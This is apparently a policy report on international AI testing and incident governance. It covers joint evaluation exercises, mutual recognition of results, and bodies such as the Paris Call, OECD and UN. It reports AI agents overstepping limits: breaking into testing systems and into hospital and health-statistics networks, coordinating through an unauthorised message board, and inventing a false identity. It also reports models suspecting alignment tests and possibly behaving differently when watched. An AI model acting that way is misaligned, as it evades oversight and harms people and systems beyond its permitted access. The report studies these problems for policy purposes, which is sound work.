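After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new name, which drops the word "safety", as reflecting long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

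The network's members published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that they completed the guide in time for a meeting in Seoul that summer. The guide covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out most of the special problems of testing agents and all tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Those tests are the most relevant to accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

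### What the joint exercises found

The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | General knowledge, languages, and accuracy in answering from a given text | Safeguards in ten languages | Agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for fraud and leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
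| Size | A pilot | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 hacking tasks with ten attempts at each |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU, France and South Korea |

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though privacy safeguards were weaker in English.

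A third model, acting as an automated judge, graded the same answers. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The Japanese rate is larger than the average gap between the two models, so an institute that relied on the judge alone could rank them wrongly. The judge was often too lenient when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether a DNA test was possible. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, which the human grader had rejected.

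Translation also caused problems. Canada's institute found that a prompt meant to test respect for copyright used T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A model that helped to copy the poem would fail the test even though copying it is legal in Canada.

The institutes changed their methods for the third exercise by using two judges instead of one, keeping the judges' ratings separate so as not to influence the human graders, and recording problems such as invented facts and inconsistent reasoning. But the judges did worse on agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, they classed a request to move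 money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

The two agents passed an average of about 46% and 23% of the fraud and data-leak tasks. These rates measure more than danger, because an agent could also fail some tasks by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in execution failures. A government that treated the pass rate as a safety score would therefore mistake an incompetent agent for a dangerous one. The results also came from a single run for each language and model, and a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

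In the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process and produce brought almost no extra successes. Repeating the task mattered more. In one set of 79 tasks, one model had mixed results on 45 (57%), succeeding in some attempts and failing in others. An institute that allowed one attempt could therefore judge this model's abilities very differently from one that allowed ten.

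The published accounts also contradict each other. Seah and colleagues report that higher temperatures reduced Model E's success but hardly affected Model F, while the shorter summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, reports the reverse. Because the models are anonymous, an outsider cannot rerun the tests to check which account is right.

No joint exercise from 2026 has been published. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for one in their November review of the network's work and found only the original three exercises. No published joint test therefore covers the newest models in use.

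### When a model suspects a test

Better methods can make two institutes' results agree even when both are wrong. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

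A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it would behave differently in real use, but the effect on test results could be large if it did. Suppose an agent deletes files in 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, an institute will measure a deletion rate of about 1.4%. A second institute using the same method will get about the same figure and appear to confirm it. Running more tasks will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

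Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the third joint exercise, an agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as a simulation. It might have refused if the task had looked real.

Evidence that a model can do something dangerous is more reliable than evidence that it can't, because a model cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks. But testers still have to rule out cheating, such as finding the answers online. In one hacking test that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, though it did no damage.

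NAAIMES advises testers to report, alongside the score, any signs that the model suspected it was being tested, but warns that a model may suspect this without its output showing it. A government considering a foreign result should therefore also look at accident reports and logs from real use. Such evidence may become harder to collect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the UK finding, that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

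### Accepting another country's results

Governments could apply mutual recognition to tests as well as accident reports, accepting one another's results instead of repeating the work. This would save money and let scarce experts examine more models. Countries could divide the work as they did in the joint exercises, where each institute checked one to three languages for which it had fluent speakers. Few could have covered all ten alone. Countries with no testing institute would benefit even more, because they could get results they couldn't produce themselves.

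Chemical safety offers a precedent. Since 1981, OECD countries have accepted safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories follow agreed test methods and quality rules. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. AI institutes could likewise share data without accepting one another's conclusions. But a model, unlike a chemical, can change quickly after it is tested, so recognition would have to apply only to the version the institute tested.

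Countries that share tests, like those that share standards, could all make the same mistake, such as relying on the same lenient automated judge. Countries that don't run the tests themselves would have less chance of noticing. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada had no documented role in running them. Kenya wrote fraud and phishing tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The public record doesn't show whether Kenya and Canada chose this division of work. Either way, access to another country's results would not give Kenya the means to check how well a model behaves in Kiswahili, one of the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable.

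Publishing test questions can make the results unreliable. The prompts from the second exercise are public, so developers may train new models on them, even by accident, and those models could score better without being safer. The shared public repository planned in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) could create the same problem if it included test questions. Keeping questions secret avoids this but prevents other countries from inspecting them. Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive details. Institutes could also publish old questions and keep new ones private.

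A recognised institute also needs access to the models, which companies can refuse and their governments can block. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists the affected models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026). The US had reversed the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). A country that relied on British results would have had no say in either decision.

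An institute's own accidents can also interrupt its work. UK AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. During the pause, governments with no other source of such tests would have had to wait or approve models without them.

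Countries disagree about how much risk is acceptable. One may tolerate an agent that deletes files in 4% of tasks because a person checks its work, while another may want to use the same agent in hospitals with little supervision. If the first country reports only a "pass", the second cannot tell whether the agent meets its own limit.

A government can keep some independence with little work by repeating a small part of a foreign test. Suppose another country reports a deletion rate of 1%, and the government runs 50 tasks of its own. It will see two or more deletions 97% of the time if the true rate is 10%, but only 9% of the time if the true rate is 1%, so two deletions would be a good reason to investigate further. The check would be most useful with new tasks, written in the country's own language and similar enough to ordinary work that the agent is less likely to identify them as a test.

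## Which international bodies should coordinate the work

Sharing accident records, warnings and test results requires someone to keep the list of duty officers up to date, call meetings and notice when a member stops taking part. Some governments want small groups of willing countries and companies to do this. Others would give the job to an established organisation such as the OECD, to the United Nations (UN) or to a new agency. Their choice will affect how soon the work can start, whether China, the US and poorer countries take part, and what happens when a member breaks a promise.

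### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France tried the small-group approach on 9 November 2026, when he brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Governments and companies signed the same declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The table, which follows the Dutch government's version of the text, separates the firm promises in the declaration's three commitments from the weaker statements.

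| Commitment | What signatories promise | What they only recognise or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | A common framework for frontier models, and publication of non-sensitive test findings in a standard format | The role that the network of testing institutes "can play" |
| Responsibility | To follow national authorities' safety standards, disclose models' abilities and known risks, and have a way to shut models down | Outside testing "where appropriate", and the need for clear liability laws when large-scale harm crosses borders |
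| Warnings | Information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and confidential channels for whistleblowers | The value of common incident categories and timely alerts, and whether a "cooperation mechanism would help" |

The developers' promise to be able to shut down their models is one of their firmest. It covers training and internal use, which matters because the break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal test. But it applies only to operations within a developer's control, so it does not cover a copy running on someone else's computers. The promise to follow national standards adds little in the EU, where companies must obey the law anyway, and nothing in countries without such standards.

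The wording on warnings is weaker. If the company in the Portuguese hospital example had signed the Paris Call, it should have been able to stop its agent, but it would not have promised to tell Portugal by any deadline.

The offices of the French president and the Canadian prime minister published slightly different versions of the declaration. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word from the same sentence. Neither version creates a body to check whether signatories keep their promises.

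The lists of signatories differ too, partly because more leaders signed after the meeting. Canada's list of 9 November has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits the company Sakana AI. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion but that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

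The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit in Paris, complained that the Call's signatories have not agreed on a level of risk at which they must stop, and that companies face no penalty for breaking their promises. CeSIA had already argued for binding limits. Its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* predicts that companies will abandon, circumvent or ignore voluntary principles. CeSIA also helped launch the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, a global appeal for "red lines" that AI must not cross. The appeal has more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

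Macron could reply that a declaration with penalties would have taken far longer to negotiate and attracted fewer companies. He has also suggested giving the Call some force by requiring companies to agree to its principles before they can enter a market. If the whole EU did this, Google and Meta would have to accept the principles or give up about 450 million potential customers. The US might retaliate with trade measures.

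### The G7 and the OECD

The OECD already employs specialists in AI policy, whereas a declaration does not provide any staff. It runs the incident monitor and the common reporting format, and manages a reporting scheme for the G7, a group of seven large democracies.

In 2023, through the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, developers have been able to report on how they follow the code by answering questions about how they identify risks, secure their models and manage incidents. The OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had taken part by the time of an OECD analysis in September 2025.

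The answers make companies easier to compare, but companies describe their own procedures and the OECD does not audit them. The scheme also does not collect reports of individual accidents. Portugal could learn from a company's answers that the company had an incident response team, but not that one of its agents had just entered a hospital network.

China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and few poorer countries belong to the OECD, but the two bodies' work can still spread to non-members. The OECD adopted principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019, and a month later the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, endorsed principles drawn from them. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the UK plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development. But the G20 works by consensus,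 so the US could block any standards it disliked.

### The United Nations

On 23 September 2026, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed the OpenAI accident involving Medicare statistics.

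Most of the invited experts asked for ways to deal with accidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a common way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted faster reporting and secure channels for sharing new threats, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which was broken into in July, suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents do.

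The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the US, China, Russia, France and the UK can each veto a resolution. The US opposed new global controls at a Council meeting on AI. Russia wanted each country to decide on its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The Council is also responsible only for international peace and security, which might cover a runaway AI agent in a power grid but would not cover a faulty cancer app.

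The UN's wider programme relies on persuasion. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all UN members. GDN Online reported that the meeting was not meant to produce a treaty. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries that attended had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

Guterres went further at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, urging governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. He thinks more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wants common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot afford to implement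 them.

It is unclear how much power the overseers would have. Three days before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, but described it as "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

The UN's main advantage is its reach. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports, citing the World Bank, that rich countries have 500 teams for handling incidents such as cybersecurity breaches, compared with six in the poorest countries. A government without such a team could receive a warning and be unable to act on it. Participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which would help poorer countries run their own tests, but these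 countries would also need people trained to respond to accidents.

### Shared scientific evidence

Countries can more easily agree on precautions if they agree on the facts. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023. Bengio leads the work, and China is among the countries that have nominated advisers. The experts who write the report have the final say over its contents, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. The AI report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can accept its findings without committing itself to any policy.

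The report helps with accident prevention by giving officials in different countries the same account of how reliable safety tests are and where the evidence is thin. It draws mainly on public research, so it cannot make up for what companies keep secret. Although the report is independent, the US withheld its backing from the 2026 edition.

The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members and Bengio as a co-chair. The General Assembly approved their appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay voting against. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel warned in June that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, describing how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The brief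 gave every government evidence it could use from one company's accident, though it came two months after the event.

The two projects overlap and compete for some of the same experts' time, and neither can settle disputes about policy. At the Security Council, speakers mostly agreed on how serious the danger was but not on what to do about it, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

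### The American objection and China's alternative

The US opposes global AI rules but accepts some cooperation. It has agreed to set up an alert channel with China, and its testing institute belongs to the international network. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or create new global governance. He said the US wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He acknowledged that the technology also had harmful elements that needed careful management.

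There are good reasons to be wary of global rules. A rule for today's models could be obsolete before enough countries ratify it. The EU has been late with its own AI standards even though its members share a legal system and a market. A universal body would also give votes to governments that want to hold American companies back or learn their secrets, and some might use safety as a pretext for censorship.

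Other countries can reply that American decisions already affect them. Australians had no say in how OpenAI contained the agent that entered their health statistics service. US national rules could protect them only if the federal government chose to count harm abroad, and lawmakers can easily leave foreign regulators out, as California's did in its reporting law.

China supports global governance of AI in principle. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony". President Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In Shenzhen, he urged China and the US to coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese government's account of that meeting describes no specific mechanism.

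In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate national rules and prevent a few countries and companies from monopolising AI. This appeals to governments that fear exclusion, and a body centred on China could reach Chinese developers that the Paris Call and the G7 do not. The proposal emphasised access to AI more than investigating accidents. The US is unlikely to join an organisation that its main rival designed and hosts, and other countries may wonder how candidly it would discuss a Chinese model's failure.

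### An atomic energy agency for AI?

CeSIA wants an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, an idea Guterres endorsed in 2023. CeSIA acknowledges that data centres differ from nuclear plants, but thinks some inspection and verification methods could work for AI too. Others prefer an agency modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. The table compares what the two agencies do with what an AI agency might do about accidents.

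| Function | Nuclear energy | Aviation | Would it work for AI accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Mostly advisory | Countries must follow them or declare where they differ | Yes, with faster revision |
| Reviews of national regulators | By invitation | Regular audits | Yes, once countries have AI regulators |
| Accident inquiries | Expert missions by invitation | Agreed rules on who investigates | Yes, if developers keep and share logs |
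| Physical inspection | Inspectors measure and seal nuclear material | National authorities inspect aircraft | Poorly, because software is easy to copy and change |
| Exclusion | Export controls on nuclear technology | Countries can refuse foreign airlines | Partly, but nobody can recall published weights |

The IAEA is best known for checking that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, which has little to do with accidents. Its inspectors cannot close a dangerous reactor, and countries can generally decline its safety advice. The Soviet Union was a member when Chernobyl exploded, as was Japan when the Fukushima plant melted down in 2011. An AI agency with inspectors might verify a limit on chips in a data centre, but counting chips would not show whether an AI agent deletes hospital records.

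Aviation is the better model for learning from accidents. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry. It must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based. Each may send a representative. Investigators aim to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. They normally issue a preliminary report within 30 days.

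Under these rules, Portugal would lead the investigation of the hospital accident, and American investigators would take part, advised by the developer's engineers. Portugal would get evidence it could not obtain alone, and other countries would receive the lessons. A group of governments could agree to this without creating an agency. They would need a threshold for which failures to investigate, because AI agents cause far more minor failures than airliners do. They would also have to decide how to handle logs that contain trade secrets or methods a hacker could copy.

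Enforcement in aviation depends on national governments. If a country's aviation authority falls below ICAO's standards, the US can stop that country's airlines from adding American routes. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something similar for AI. An international body would certify countries' regulation, and members would refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or to sell those countries important components.

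Small countries want some of this power too. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked in Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and she said it should be a condition of sale. Such a condition would help with a service that runs on the developer's servers, but it would not help against an agent that broke into a Barbadian bank from abroad, because Barbados would never have bought that agent.

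Exclusion works in aviation because the largest markets back the rules. In AI, the United States has the leading developers and opposes such rules, and few governments would give up American models in protest. American support was important in creating both ICAO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The US hosted the 1944 conference that produced ICAO's founding treaty, and President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953. The IAEA opened less than four years later, which is fast for a treaty organisation but longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the EU's adoption of its AI Act.

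### Voluntary or binding?

A binding agreement protects careful companies from being undercut by reckless ones, and it can outlast a change of leadership. A voluntary agreement is quicker to make and easier to revise, and companies can sign it directly. Who joins largely determines which kind prevents more accidents.

Suppose ten developers would each cause ten serious accidents a year, and a precaution would halve the number for any developer that took it. Three developers take it without any agreement, so the total is 85. Eight then sign a voluntary pledge, but only five take the precaution, including the three that already did, and the total falls to 75. Suppose governments instead negotiate a binding treaty that covers only four developers because the others' home countries stay out. If all four comply and only one was already taking the precaution, the total falls to 70. If the treaty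 covers only the three that were already taking it, the total stays at 85.

This is a problem both for a treaty without the US and China and for the Paris Call, which may appeal most to companies that already do much of what it asks. Earlier pledges have had mixed results. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, in February 2025. Many did, but several missed the deadline, and no one could penalise them.

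Guterres also warned that voluntary pauses in AI development will not solve the problem if they are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His objection is weaker for accident reports, because others can use a warning even if only one company shares it, whereas a company that pauses alone may fall behind.

Binding agreements also fail when governments no longer want to follow them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. A treaty on AI accidents would need a way to detect any that governments conceal, because an AI agent's failure, unlike a nuclear test, leaves no radioactive fallout that neighbouring countries can measure.

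Governments could start by making only a few duties binding, such as preserving logs and warning a country when an AI agent has entered the systems of its hospitals or power grid. Countries could adopt these duties without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable or how fast AI should develop, and the duties would cost little for a company that has no accidents. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, though his example was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Common tests and limits on risk could stay voluntary until researchers can measure the dangers more reliably.

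### Dividing the work

No existing body does well on every criterion. The table compares them as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Paris Call | G7 and OECD | UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 18 leaders of countries and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count | 7 and 38 countries | 193 countries |
| Speed | Fast to sign, with no deadlines for carrying it out | Months to a few years | Slow to reach agreement |
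| Expertise | Several leading developers take part | Specialist staff and incident data | A scientific panel, but little capacity to test models |
| Enforcement | None of its own | Publicity and peer pressure | Only through the Security Council, subject to vetoes |
| China | Has not signed | Not a member, but can join in through the G20 | Member |
| Poorer countries | Few, including Sierra Leone | Few | Nearly all |

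These bodies could divide the work according to their strengths. The OECD could maintain the common format for reports, and a small group of countries could run drills for urgent warnings because its members already have duty officers. The UN could pass warnings on to countries outside the group and help them build response teams. This would work only if the small group agreed to warn any country in danger, whether or not that country had signed an agreement.

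China could also take part in some of the work without joining the group, for instance by using the same report format. The US could use that format without accepting global rules, since it does not limit what US companies build. Ng reported that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where they could endorse common incident categories.

Spreading the work over several bodies can strain small governments. In the autumn of 2026 alone, governments could choose between the Paris Call, the Bridgetown summit and an appeal from Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models. Thirty-two countries had signed the appeal by 20 November. France did not sign it when it came out in September, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Large governments can send a delegation to everything, but a small one may have a single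 official for AI, who is also the person other countries would need to reach in an emergency.
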